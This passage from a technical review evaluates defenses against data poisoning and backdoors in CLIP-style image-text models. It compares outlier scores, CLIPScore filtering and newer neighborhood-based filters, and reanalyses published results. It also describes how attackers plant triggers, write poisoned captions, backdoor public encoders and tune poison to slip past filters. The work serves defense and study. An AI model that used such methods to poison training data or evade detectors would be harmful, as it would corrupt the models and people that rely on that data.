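This approach works only if the attack succeeds on the first model. This limitation matters less when the second model is trained in the same way, because poison that fails on the first will probably also fail on the second. But if a defender scores the data with a small model and then trains a much larger one, the larger model may learn a trigger that the smaller one missed.

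### Using a public encoder as it is

A defender who uses a public model such as OpenAI's CLIP as a frozen encoder trains only once and saves the 100 GPU-hours.

How much time a frozen encoder saves depends on what the defender does with the embeddings. Li and colleagues timed their filter, which combines several comparisons of image and text neighborhoods, on a machine with six H100 GPUs. On their largest corpus, of 591,753 pairs, embedding and initial scoring took 79 to 107 minutes depending on the encoder, and the later steps took another 111 to 128. That is over three hours for about a quarter as many pairs as Huang and colleagues scored in 15 minutes. Li and colleagues' filter takes longer because it does more work per pair, including embedding captions again with phrases removed, not because the encoder is frozen.

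Another advantage of a frozen encoder is that the attacker's pairs did not influence it, provided they were not in its training data. If the defender instead trains an encoder on the suspect corpus, the attacker influences the embeddings used for detection. However, an attacker can also download the public encoder and adjust the poison until it passes the filter. Li and colleagues simulated this against their own filter by optimizing poisoned images on the public encoder it used. For one attack, which combines a trigger word with slight changes to the image, recall fell from 100% to 17%. The attack also became weaker, and its average success rate on an undefended model dropped from 26% to 15%.

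### What a patch does to each encoder

In the earlier example, a photo of a dog with a checkerboard patch has the caption "a photo of a banana". An encoder trained on the poisoned corpus learns to respond strongly to the patch, because the patch appears only with banana captions, while thousands of other dog photos have captions about dogs. The embedding of every patched photo therefore moves away from the embeddings of photos it would otherwise resemble.

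A public encoder was not trained to associate the patch with anything. ViT-B/32, a common version of CLIP, divides a 224×224-pixel image into 49 squares of 32×32 pixels, so a 16×16 patch covers a quarter of one square. Captions rarely mention such a small detail, and contrastive training does little to make an encoder preserve details that captions omit. The patched dog image's embedding may therefore stay among those of other dog images, with an ordinary k-distance and a DAO score near 1.

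In a frozen encoder, the poisoned pair is still unusual because its image and caption don't match. The image looks like a typical dog and the caption reads like a typical caption about bananas, so their embeddings are far apart. CLIPScore filtering detects this mismatch by removing the pairs whose image and caption are least similar. In tests by Li and colleagues, it found 97.4% of the patched pairs while flagging 4.55% of the clean ones. Corpus builders already use this filter to improve data quality, but it doesn't help against clean-label attacks, because their captions match their images.

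The case against frozen encoders is strongest for small patches and faint overlays. Other triggers may be easier for them to separate. A color filter, for example, changes every pixel, and an encoder that distinguishes daylight from sunset might group tinted photographs together.

### Density scores in a frozen CLIP model

Li and colleagues measured how well image density alone, computed with OpenAI's frozen ViT-B/32, separates poisoned from clean pairs. They set the cutoff to flag 5% of the clean pairs, so flagging pairs at random at the same rate would find 5% of the poisoned ones.

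| Attack | How it works | Success rate, no defense | Poison found by image density |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Optimized visual trigger with natural captions | 69.8% | 5% |
| Shadowcast | Links one concept to another, no added trigger | 97.2% | 3% |
| MP-Nav | As Shadowcast, with carefully chosen concepts and images | 94.3% | 75% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Trigger word plus slight image changes | 79.9% | 4% |
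| Concept-Guided Backdoor | A concept already in natural images acts as the trigger | 100% | 7% |

Four of the five results are close to chance. Li and colleagues say MP-Nav is the exception because it selects poisoned images from one visual neighborhood. Such images are crowded together, so a score based on isolation might not detect them.

This is weaker evidence against frozen encoders than it seems. None of the five attacks uses a simple patch, and the researchers chose them because each pair looks plausible on its own. They also appear to have searched the whole corpus for neighbors, as they did for their other features, whereas SLOF and DAO search a small random batch.

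The published numbers for BadCLIP are also inconsistent. In the experiment that produced these density figures, image-caption similarity has a recall of 2% at a 5% FPR. In the comparison of complete filters, CLIPScore filtering, which uses the same kind of similarity, has a recall of 97.73% at an FPR of 3.60%. The undefended attack succeeds about 70% of the time in both experiments, so a much weaker attack in one of them can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues do not comment on it, and until someone explains it, the density figure for BadCLIP deserves some caution too.

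### Public encoders are not interchangeable

The choice of public encoder can matter as much as the choice of score. Li and colleagues developed their filter with ViT-B/32, then ran it with four other encoders on the same corpora and with the same settings. The first column of results below averages their recall figures over all 19 attacks. The others cover the patch attack, BadCLIP++ (a successor to BadCLIP) and C² Attack, which manipulates concepts.

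| Frozen encoder | Mean recall, 19 attacks | Patch | BadCLIP++ | C² Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 100% | 1% | 99.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 100% | 62% | 20% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 12% | 10% | 0% |

RN50 is a convolutional network, ViT-B/16 uses smaller image patches than ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and SigLIP is a related model from Google with a different training loss. Although ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are similar, replacing ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 reduced recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%.

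A drop from 98% to between 28% and 72% suggests that the filter's settings suit ViT-B/32 better than public encoders in general. This filter uses captions as well as images, so the figures do not carry over directly to DAO. A defender should still plant some known poison in a copy of the corpus and test the exact encoder and settings before relying on them.

### The 2026 rerun

Li and colleagues also ran Huang and colleagues' detector on their 19 attacks. Its mean recall was 7.41% at a mean FPR of 3.76%, not much better than removing pairs at random. On the patch attack, recall was 4.80% at an FPR of 4.95%, although Huang and colleagues had reported an AUC of 99.86% for patches.

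The detector's results varied around these averages. It found half the poison on Shadowcast, and without that attack its mean recall would be 5.0%. On three of the corpora it flagged no pairs at all, poisoned or clean. This is strange because the method ranks every pair, so a cutoff at, say, the top 5% would always flag some. The detector's documented commands end with an AUC, so users have to add a cutoff to remove pairs. Li and colleagues do not say which cutoff they used, and the three empty results may come from the cutoff or from failed runs.

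The cutoff cannot explain the patch result, though, as a short calculation shows. For each of the $n$ poisoned pairs, let $f_i$ be the share of clean pairs that score higher than pair $i$. These shares average out to 1 minus the AUC:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i = 1-\mathrm{AUC} = 0.0014$$

A filter that flags 4.95% of clean pairs misses poisoned pair $i$ only if $f_i$ is at least 0.0495. If $m$ is the share of poisoned pairs it misses, then

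$$0.0495\,m \le 0.0014 \quad\text{so that}\quad m \le 0.028$$

Any detector with an AUC of 99.86% must therefore find at least 97% of the poison at this FPR, but the rerun found less than 5%. The scores themselves must have differed because of the corpus, the amount of poison or the encoder.

### Why the scores were different

The corpus for the patch attack was a subset of CC3M with about 100,000 pairs, compared with 2.3 million in the original experiments. A model trained on so few pairs represents ordinary images worse, which could make outlier scores noisier. But it can still learn the trigger, since Carlini and Terzis successfully backdoored models trained on 50,000 pairs.

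The poisoning rate was probably higher than in the original. Li and colleagues do not give a count for this attack, but all their recall figures for it are multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 poisoned pairs. That would be about 0.5% of the corpus, fifty times the 0.01% that Huang and colleagues used for patches. A batch of 2,048 would then contain about ten triggered images. With $k=16$, most of them would still have some clean neighbors, so their outlier scores should fall, but detection should still do better than guessing.

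Pooling across GPUs could have made the crowding much worse. If the rerun pooled embeddings from all six GPUs, with batches of 2,048 each, the reference sample would have contained about 61 triggered images. That is enough to fill a neighborhood of 16, so SLOF and DAO would miss the group.

However, the exact recall is evidence against this explanation. When triggered images fill one another's neighborhoods, their scores are close to 1, so hardly any should reach the top 5%. The rerun flagged 24 of the 500 poisoned pairs, and random guessing at an FPR of 4.95% would flag about 25. The triggered images seem to have had the same spread of scores as clean images, as one would expect if the patch barely affects the encoder's output.

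The most likely explanation is therefore that the rerun scored the corpus with an encoder that had never been trained on it. Li and colleagues do not name the encoder, and they promise code for their own filter only once the paper is accepted. They write that they used official implementations and recommended configurations where available, which would mean training on the suspect corpus first. But their threat model gives the defender access to public encoders and not to a trained victim model. Their smallest corpus also has only 512 pairs, a quarter of one standard batch, which is too few to train a useful CLIP model from scratch, so they probably used a pretrained encoder for at least that corpus.

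The released materials make such a substitution easy. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms links to pretrained weights from the original experiments and includes a notebook that loads one of those models. Someone could use that model to score a different poisoned corpus without getting an error message. The model would have learned the trigger in its own training data, but not necessarily the one in the new corpus.

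Someone could test this directly by scoring the 100,000-pair corpus once with frozen ViT-B/32 and once with a model trained on that corpus, keeping the batch size, $k$ and cutoff the same. At the rate Huang and colleagues reported, the training would take only four to five A100 GPU-hours. If the trained encoder finds the patches and the frozen one does not, both papers' numbers could be correct. If both encoders fail, the original result may depend on a large corpus or a very low poisoning rate.

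For now, the rerun is good evidence that the detector can fail completely when someone else sets it up. But it is unclear whether Li and colleagues followed the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, so the rerun is weak evidence against that procedure.

### The patch results after training

Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered corpora and measured how much the attack success rate fell. The results for the patch attack look too unstable to use, because removing 4.80% of the poison with the rerun detector cut the success rate by 62.5 percentage points, while removing all of it with their own filter cut the rate by only 37.5 points.

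Most of the reported changes for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, or one eighth, and the rest are multiples of one thirteenth, as would happen if the researchers had tested the trigger on only 8 or 13 images. With 8 images, a difference of 25 points would be two images.

Each defense was compared with its own undefended model, and the attack success rates of these models differed as well. VDC, a filter that uses a vision-language model to check captions against images, lowered the rate by 87.5 points, so its undefended model must have started at 87.5% or higher. With SafeCLIP, a defense that changes the training itself, the rate rose by 75 points, so its undefended model cannot have started above 25%. Li and colleagues report that their filter left a success rate of at most 10% on this attack. Since the reduction was 37.5 points, their undefended model started between 37.5% and 47.5%.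 Their filter may have removed the backdoor completely and still have shown a smaller reduction than the detector that missed nearly all the poison.

### When the public encoder has a backdoor of its own

Public encoders learn from web data too, so they can contain backdoors. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger from a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the trigger works on 98.8% of images in ImageNet's validation set once the target caption is added to the list of categories. They also released deliberately backdoored models for testing detectors. The documentation labels these models clearly, but an unlabeled copy would look like any other CLIP checkpoint.

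Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, detect backdoors in text encoders by inserting an artificial word vector at the start of a set of prompts and adjusting it until it produces the signs of a backdoor, chiefly near-identical internal representations of all the words in a prompt. On 3,600 models, some with planted backdoors and some without, the method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 89.90%. Checking one model takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card. They also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody had planted as far as they could tell. Their work covers only triggers in text, so it is indirect evidence about the image encoders that outlier scores use, but it shows that an official release from a well-known laboratory is not guaranteed to be free of such features.

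A backdoor in the scoring encoder would affect outlier scores and CLIPScore differently. Suppose the encoder was trained on the same patched dogs with banana captions as the suspect corpus contains. Outlier scores should work better, because the encoder has learned the trigger and separates patched images from other dogs, just as a model trained on the suspect corpus would. CLIPScore filtering would work worse, because the encoder has also learned to place patched images near banana captions, so the false pairs look well matched and pass the filter. This is inferred from how the two scores work, not from experiments, but it is a reason to compute both.

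An attacker who builds and publishes the encoder is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues assume such an attacker, who controls the training loss and can choose where triggered inputs land in the embedding space. The attacker could place patched images inside a dense group of banana photographs, where they would not look isolated or badly captioned. In most threat models for filtering, the attacker can alter only the training data, so this attack is excluded.

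The defender can lower the risk by getting the encoder from its original publisher and checking the file's hash. An encoder released before the suspect images went online cannot have learned a trigger from them, but for the same reason it may not separate small patches from ordinary pictures. One compromised encoder is less likely to hide the poison if the defender scores the pairs with two unrelated encoders and reviews those that either one ranks highly. Ordinary public encoders disagree about many of the same attacks, so disagreement between the two is not a sign of tampering.

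## Which attacks the scores catch and which they miss

Outlier scores are most likely to catch poisoned pairs when they come from an encoder trained on the suspect corpus, and Huang and colleagues tested them in that setting. They planted ten attacks in CC3M, one at a time, and trained two models on each poisoned copy, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with ViT-B/16. The scores ranked nearly all the poisoned pairs above nearly all the clean ones with ResNet-50, but missed much more of the poison with ViT-B/16.

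### Ten attacks and two encoders

Six of the attacks add a single trigger to images and give them false captions about bananas. The triggers are the checkerboard patch, a color filter called Nashville, a faint overlay of Hello Kitty (Blend), a periodic pattern (SIG), a slight warping (WaNet), and a pattern from a trained image generator (BLTO). The seventh attack is the clean-label version of the patch. Two more combine the patch, Nashville and WaNet. One uses a single target for all three triggers, and the other uses several targets. The tenth is targeted poisoning, which repeats one unaltered image with many false captions.

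Huang and colleagues ran a coarse search for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. With ResNet-50, they settled on 0.01% for the patch and for targeted poisoning, 0.07% for the clean-label attack and 0.1% for the rest. In their 2.3-million-pair copy of CC3M, that is about 230, 1,600 and 2,300 pairs. At these rates, the attacks succeeded 67% to 100% of the time. ViT-B/16 was harder to attack. They used a rate of 0.1% for the patch on that model, and several attacks mostly failed, with success rates as low as 12%.

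Each cell below gives the AUC and then the FPR@95, both in percent.

| Attack | ResNet-50, k-distance | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, k-distance | ViT-B/16, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.75 / 0.32 | 99.86 / 0.28 | 98.48 / 6.23 | 95.27 / 30.33 |
| Clean-label patch | 96.75 / 12.75 | 97.06 / 11.45 | 69.22 / 84.17 | 70.82 / 79.76 |
| Blend | 99.82 / 0.03 | 99.88 / 0.03 | 99.68 / 0.07 | 84.50 / 71.68 |
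| Three triggers, several targets | 98.50 / 5.85 | 98.76 / 4.30 | 78.28 / 68.86 | 86.81 / 55.10 |
| Targeted poisoning | 99.96 / 0.05 | 99.96 / 0.06 | 95.71 / 6.10 | 98.16 / 6.82 |

With ResNet-50, SLOF and DAO reach an AUC between 97% and 99.96% on all ten attacks. Within that range, a small drop in AUC can mean many more clean pairs lost. Using DAO to remove 95% of the patched pairs would also remove about 6,400 clean pairs. For the clean-label attack, removing the same share of poisoned pairs would also remove about 263,000 clean pairs, more than a tenth of the corpus, although the AUC is less than three points lower.

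Detection works better with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/16, and the difference is larger than Huang and colleagues suggest when they describe it as slight. With ViT-B/16, removing 95% of the patched pairs by DAO score would also remove about 700,000 clean pairs, even though the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

The computing time that Huang and colleagues report is consistent with one training run per attack and encoder, so differences of a tenth of a point between these figures mean little. The targeted poisoning test uses only one image, chosen at random and repeated in all 230 or so poisoned pairs. The AUC of 99.96% shows that this image was an outlier, but another image might not be.

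### Larger and different corpora

Huang and colleagues repeated nine of the attacks, all except BLTO, on CC12M and RedCaps with ResNet-50. On CC12M, DAO's AUC was at least 99.3% for eight of the nine attacks but 89.7% for the clean-label attack, whose backdoor worked 91.5% of the time. On RedCaps, the AUC for the clean-label attack was 89.1%, and its backdoor worked 94.9% of the time. On this evidence, clean-label poison is the main weakness of the scores, even with the better encoder.

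RedCaps also produced a surprise. DAO's AUC for the ordinary patch fell to 93.75%, although the backdoor worked on 96.9% of test images. The cause is probably not DAO itself, because k-distance, LID, isolation forest and a detector based on a quite different principle all landed between 93.2% and 94.0%. An AUC of 93.75% is what we would see if one poisoned pair in eight looked like a random clean pair and the rest ranked perfectly:

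$$\frac{1}{8}\times 50\% + \frac{7}{8}\times 100\% = 93.75\%$$

Some of the patched images may have kept ordinary embeddings, but the published results don't show which ones did or why. Huang and colleagues call the findings on both corpora consistent with those on CC3M. That description is fair for the color filter, the overlay and the periodic pattern, but less so for the patch on RedCaps.

### Which encoder and which score to use

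The results favor ResNet-50 as the scoring encoder, and Huang and colleagues recommend it even to a defender who wants to train a different model on the cleaned corpus. DAO with ResNet-50 detected Blend and SIG with AUCs of 99.88% and 99.69%, even though both attacks succeeded more often on ViT-B/16 (95.8% and 82.9%) than on ResNet-50 (75.9% and 67.3%). A vision transformer might still learn an untested trigger that ResNet-50 does not, and the scores could then miss it.

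The choice between SLOF and DAO makes little difference. With ResNet-50, their AUCs differ by at most 0.04 points on CC3M. With ViT-B/16, SLOF does better on eight of the ten attacks, by up to four points on Blend. These results on poisoned CLIP models don't support the theoretical case for DAO's correction for local dimension, although Anderberg and colleagues found evidence for it in other kinds of data.

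K-distance is more useful as a second score because it fails on different attacks than DAO does. With ViT-B/16, it beats DAO on five attacks and loses on the other five, and its average AUC over all ten is 92.5%, compared with 91.5% for DAO. The largest gap is on Blend, where k-distance reaches 99.68% and DAO 84.50%.

Crowding cannot easily explain that gap, because at a poisoning rate of 0.1% a batch of 2,048 contains only about two triggered images, far too few to fill a neighborhood of 16. A likelier reason is that the overlay moves images into a sparse part of the embedding space. Suppose a triggered image has a k-distance of 0.8 and its neighbors have k-distances of 0.75, while most clean images have 0.4. The triggered image's k-distance is twice the usual value, but its SLOF is only about 1.07. SLOF would then fail to flag it for the same reason it doesn't flag a harmless scan of an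 old map, which is that it compares each image only with its neighbors. Nobody appears to have measured the neighbors' k-distances to check this.

A defender who must score with a transformer should therefore check the pairs that either k-distance or SLOF ranks highly, although this flags more clean pairs. The choice of $k$ matters less. When Huang and colleagues varied it from 16 to 256 with a batch of 2,048, the AUCs of k-distance, SLOF and DAO stayed fairly steady.

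LID is a poor choice, with AUCs from 43% to 99% on ResNet-50 and from 13% to 89% on ViT-B/16, but its failures confirm the count of triggered images per batch. In targeted poisoning, all the poisoned images are copies, so the LID estimate collapses if the batch contains even one other copy. At a rate of 0.01%, 81% of the copies are the only one in their batch. If these rank near the top and the rest near the bottom, the AUC should also be about 81%. The reported values are 80.6% and 79.0% on CC3M, 80.7% on CC12M and 81.8% on RedCaps. The match also suggests that the experiments did not pool embeddings from four GPUs, since in a sample four times as large, only 44% of the copies would have been the only one.

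### How other detectors compare

Huang and colleagues ran several other detectors on the same poisoned corpora. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) records each sample's training loss and treats a low loss as a sign of poison, because supervised classifiers learn backdoors unusually fast. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output. SafeCLIP is a training method that first splits the corpus into safe and risky parts, and the comparison uses only this split.

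| Detector | AUC range, ResNet-50 | AUC range, ViT-B/16 | Hours to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 27.9–63.5% | 23.9–65.4% | 4.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 48.7–99.99% | 8.4–96.4% | 11.2 |
| SafeCLIP's split | 46.4–85.8% | 44.2–92.0% | 0.2 |
| Isolation forest | 94.0–99.95% | 54.7–92.4% | 0.3 |
| k-distance | 96.8–99.96% | 69.2–99.7% | 0.2 |
| SLOF | 97.1–99.96% | 71.5–98.5% | 0.2 |

The times are for all of CC3M on the same hardware and leave out the training of the first model.

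ABL does no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues point out that a pair's contrastive loss depends on which other pairs are in its batch, so the loss is a noisy signal. On the patch attack the AUC is 27.9%, which means poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones, whereas the method relies on their loss being lower.

Cognitive Distillation is the only other competitive method. With ResNet-50, its AUC exceeds 95% on nine of the ten attacks but is at chance on the clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because dirty-label captions follow a template, so the model learns a strong keyword much as a classifier learns a label, whereas clean-label captions vary. The right direction for the score also varies. A small mask marks a triggered image in supervised classifiers, but Huang and colleagues found that a large mask does in CLIP models, so they reversed the score.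 On ViT-B/16, the reversed score had an AUC of only 8.4% on the patch attack, so the original direction would have been right for that attack. A defender without labeled poison couldn't know which direction to use.

Isolation forest comes close to the local scores on ResNet-50 but falls well behind on ViT-B/16, where its average AUC is about 83%. Two of its published false positive rates must be wrong. For targeted poisoning on ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 99.95% and an FPR@95 of 9.46%. With that FPR, at least 5% of the poisoned pairs rank below 9.46% of the clean ones, so the AUC could be at most 99.53%. For the same attack on ViT-B/16, the FPR@95 of 0.05% implies an AUC of at least 94.9%, but the reported AUC is 81.88%. The errors don't affect the comparison with SLOF and DAO.

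SafeCLIP's split runs as fast as the local scores but catches much less poison. It does worst on the clean-label attack and on triggers that change the whole picture. On RedCaps, its AUC was 6.2% when the trigger was the Nashville image filter, which means it almost always ranked a poisoned pair as safer than a clean one.

### Why detectors built on class labels don't carry over

This comparison left out the best-known filters for backdoored training data because they need class labels. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) describes two of them, spectral signatures and activation clustering. Spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) trains a classifier on the suspect data, collects its internal representations of all the images with one label, and gives each image an outlier score based on the directions in which these representations vary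 most. Activation clustering, an early method, uses k-means to split the representations of each class into two groups. SPECTRE, a later method, uses robust statistics for the same purpose and also works class by class.

The class label does two jobs here. It removes the ordinary variation between kinds of picture, so that the split between patched and unpatched images can stand out. It also makes the poison a sizable share of the data in view. If a fraction $p$ of the points sits at distance $\delta$ from the rest, the gap between the two groups adds

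$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance along the direction that separates them. In a typical test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, 150 poisoned images join a target class of 5,000, so $p$ is about 0.03 and the factor is 0.029. In an unlabeled corpus with a poisoning rate of 0.01% the factor is 0.0001, nearly 300 times smaller. The directions with the most variance in such a corpus will separate things like photographs from drawings, and two clusters will do the same.

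A defender could build substitute classes from the captions, such as all pairs that mention bananas. CC3M has at least 1,600 such captions, since the clean-label attack used that many, so 230 patched dog images might make up as much as an eighth of the group, the kind of mixture these methods were designed for. But the defender doesn't know the target and would have to repeat the analysis for every noun in the corpus, with some false alarms each time. Huang and colleagues did not test this approach.

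### True captions

In a dirty-label attack, the false caption and the trigger, once the model has learned it, both move a poisoned image's embedding away from those of similar images. If a picture of a dog has a trigger patch and a caption about bananas, training pulls its embedding toward banana captions even if the model hasn't learned to associate the patch with bananas, because it can memorize the individual picture.

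Results on ViT-B/16 support this account. WaNet succeeded on only 12.2% of test images there, so the model had barely learned the warping as a general trigger. K-distance still separated the warped training images with an AUC of 98.45%. A defender can therefore use the first model to find dirty-label pairs even when the backdoor works poorly on that model.

In a clean-label attack, the caption is true and pulls the image toward its usual place in the embedding space, so only the trigger can make the image an outlier. If the model has learned the trigger patch only weakly, the patched image stays among ordinary pictures of bananas and its neighborhood looks normal. On ViT-B/16, the clean-label backdoor worked 19% of the time, and SLOF's AUC was 71.5%.

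The scores miss some poisoned pairs even when a clean-label attack succeeds. On CC12M and RedCaps, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but the AUC was still only about 89% to 90%.

### Several triggers and several targets

Using three triggers at once barely weakens detection if they all lead to the same target. If the triggers have several targets, DAO's FPR@95 rises from 0.20% to 4.30% with ResNet-50 and from 20.8% to 55.1% with ViT-B/16, even though the total poisoning rate is the same.

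A plausible reason is that, with several targets, the model has to learn a separate link for each trigger from only part of the poison. With a single target, every triggered image pushes the model toward the same captions. When the poison is split, the model may learn one link poorly, and the embeddings of images with that trigger will move less. Because FPR@95 depends on the 5% of poisoned pairs that are hardest to detect, one poorly learned trigger is enough to raise it sharply. Separate results for each trigger would show whether this happened, but the published figures combine them.

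This matters more for a real corpus than one would expect from the moderate drop in AUC. Several attackers could independently poison the same web data, and a cutoff that removes one attacker's pairs might leave another's in.

### Poison in the caption alone

All ten attacks work through images, and the scoring procedure takes image embeddings as its queries. An attacker can also leave the images unchanged and write false captions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks in *ToxicTextCLIP*, on models trained on one million pairs from CC3M.

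*ToxicTextCLIP* covers targeted poisoning of a chosen image and backdoors triggered by text. In the backdoor attack, captions that describe other things but contain an unusual word or a fixed sentence are paired with pictures of boats, so that a later search query containing the trigger returns boats. The attack selects captions and uses a language decoder to write more, so that even the background details fit the attack's purpose. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 95.8% of the chosen images, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method. The top search result came from the target class 98.7% of the time with the sentence trigger and 92.7% with the single word.

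A filter that removed the least fluent captions would mostly discard clean ones. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well, and these poisoned captions averaged 409 against 755 for the original web text. Defenses that change the training or repair the model also left much of the attack in place. RoCLIP re-pairs images with similar captions from a pool during training, but the sentence trigger still worked 91% of the time. It worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning with CleanCLIP and 61% with SafeCLIP.

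The text backdoors should be hard for image-based outlier scores to catch, because the pictures do show boats and the model learns the trigger mainly in its text encoder. A boat image's embedding may shift a little toward the odd captions, but training doesn't require it to move far from those of other boats. The targeted version could be easier to catch, because it resembles the targeted poisoning that Huang and colleagues tested, in which repeated false captions were enough to make an unaltered picture an outlier.

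No usable test settles either point. Li and colleagues included *ToxicTextCLIP* when they reran the outlier detector, but it was one of the three corpora on which the detector flagged nothing.

The method could also score captions, using each caption embedding as the query. Captions that share a rare trigger word might then be isolated in a random batch, as patched images are. Huang and colleagues focused on images because most known triggers are visual and poisoning images is usually more practical. The second reason applies to an attacker who buys expired domains, but it is weaker for a fresh web crawl or for Reddit, where attackers can also write the captions.

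### Attackers who know about the filter

The attackers in the ten tests did not try to avoid detection. Huang and colleagues ran one more experiment with an attacker who did. This attacker controlled training, which someone who only poisons data cannot do, and tried to lower the poisoned images' SLOF scores by adding them to the training loss. But SLOF's AUC rose from 99.86% to 100%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 17.0% to 15.9%.

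They conclude that the detector is robust because an attacker can make an image look normal within one particular neighborhood but would have to account for every neighborhood that random batches could produce. This argument is not convincing as it stands, because a triggered image in the middle of ordinary pictures would look ordinary in almost any random batch, and the attacker would not need to consider the batches one by one. The experiment also covers only one trigger at one poisoning rate. Adding the penalty left the scores higher than before, which suggests that the optimization didn't work as intended. The experiment therefore shows that this attempt failed, not that evasion is infeasible.

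Tan and Shokri's work on supervised classifiers gives reason for doubt. They also assumed an attacker who controls training, and they trained models whose internal representations of triggered and clean images were hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, filtering with spectral signatures and retraining cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%, but their adaptive backdoor still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%.

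Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker can evade detection without controlling training. Their attacker could only poison data, as in the usual threat model for web corpora. SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poisoned images in six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 6.9% and 0% in two adaptive attacks. After filtering and retraining, the two adaptive backdoors still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time. Spectral signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0% of the same poison, and activation clustering removed none.

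With access to the true labels, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean representations, though a much smaller one than usual. One of the evasive attacks was also less effective, succeeding 76.5% of the time without any defense, against 89.0% for the standard attack it was based on. The poisoned images became harder to hide as their number grew to 1,000, or 2% of the dataset. This offers little protection to CLIP, where attacks work at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.1%.

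None of these experiments used SLOF, DAO or an image-text model, so the numbers do not transfer. A small labeled dataset differs from CC3M in many ways, and a local score in a random batch might pick up a remaining difference that a class-wide method misses. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no defense can detect backdoored examples without assuming something about the data or the attack, and that methods like the ones tested assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's internal space. An attack that breaks this assumption defeats those methods, and SLOF and DAO make the same assumption in a local form.

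No one has yet tested local outlier scores against an adaptive attack on CLIP by someone who can only poison data. The high AUCs were therefore measured only against attackers who do not know about the filter or do not try to avoid it.

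## Finding plausible-looking poisons by comparing image and text neighborhoods

An attacker can evade density scores by using images that the encoder places among ordinary pictures, and can evade CLIPScore filtering by using captions that fit the images. Repetition is harder to avoid, because a few hundred pairs in a corpus of hundreds of thousands change a model only if they push it in the same direction. This can leave traces across pairs even when each pair looks normal. Some newer filters look for these traces by comparing a pair's neighbors among the images with its neighbors among the captions.

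### Checking a caption against its neighbors' captions

The comparison comes from research on ordinary labeling mistakes. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, give the example of a photograph of a train with the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The nearest images show other trains and have captions about trains, so the caption about a plane is far from theirs. The nearest captions are about planes and belong to photographs of planes, which look nothing like the train. For image $x$ and caption $y$, the score is

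$$s = d(x,y)+\beta\,s_n+\gamma\,s_m$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between image $x$ and caption $y$, which CLIPScore filtering also uses. The term $s_n$ is the average distance from $y$ to the captions of the images nearest to $x$, and $s_m$ is the average distance from $x$ to the images of the captions nearest to $y$. Both averages give less weight to a neighbor that is far away or whose own image and caption match poorly. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much $s_n$ and $s_m$ count.

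LEMoN does not clearly improve on image-caption similarity alone. Zhang and colleagues replaced the captions of 40% of the pairs in four captioning datasets with captions from other pairs. On MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, LEMoN reached an AUC of 95.6%, against 93.8% for similarity, but it needed labeled examples of wrong captions to tune its settings. With fixed settings, its AUC fell to 92.0%, and it scored lower than similarity on three of the four datasets. The fixed-setting results are the relevant ones for a defender looking for poison, who has no labeled examples.

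These tests included mistakes but no poison. The score gives less weight to badly matched neighbors, which could work against a defender. Several hundred poisoned captions about bananas may be one another's nearest neighbors, and all of them are badly matched to their images. If a matching pair has an image-caption distance of 0.70 and a poisoned pair 0.85, the fixed settings give a poisoned neighbor less than half the weight of a clean one. This lowers $s_m$ for poisoned pairs, which should score high.

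### Why a successful attack needs a shared pattern

TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published as a preprint in September 2026, uses similar comparisons but starts from what an attack has to achieve. Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's chosen behavior, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poison raises $J$ by at least $\kappa$. The increase is

$$\Delta J = R+\epsilon\sum_{z} I(z)\ \ge\ \kappa$$

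where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $z$ is a pattern that several poisoned pairs share, such as a trigger or a phrase, and $I(z)$ is the combined effect of the pairs that carry it. $R$ covers everything that this approximation leaves out. If $R$ is smaller than $\kappa$, at least one shared pattern must have a positive effect.

That effect depends on how many poisoned pairs carry the pattern and on whether their gradients, the changes they make to the model's weights, add up or cancel. For one linear layer, the similarity between the gradients of pairs $i$ and $j$ is a product:

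$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation that enters the layer for pair $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Two pairs reinforce each other if their representations are similar and their gradients point in similar directions.

The argument shows that the pairs in a successful poison set cannot all pull in unrelated directions. A defender may still be unable to see the shared direction, because $h$ and $\delta$ belong to a model that nobody has trained yet. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the separation of poisoned from clean pairs as a prediction to test. Natural data can also hide the repetition, because CC3M already has many more captions about bananas than a patch attack needs to add.

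### Six features

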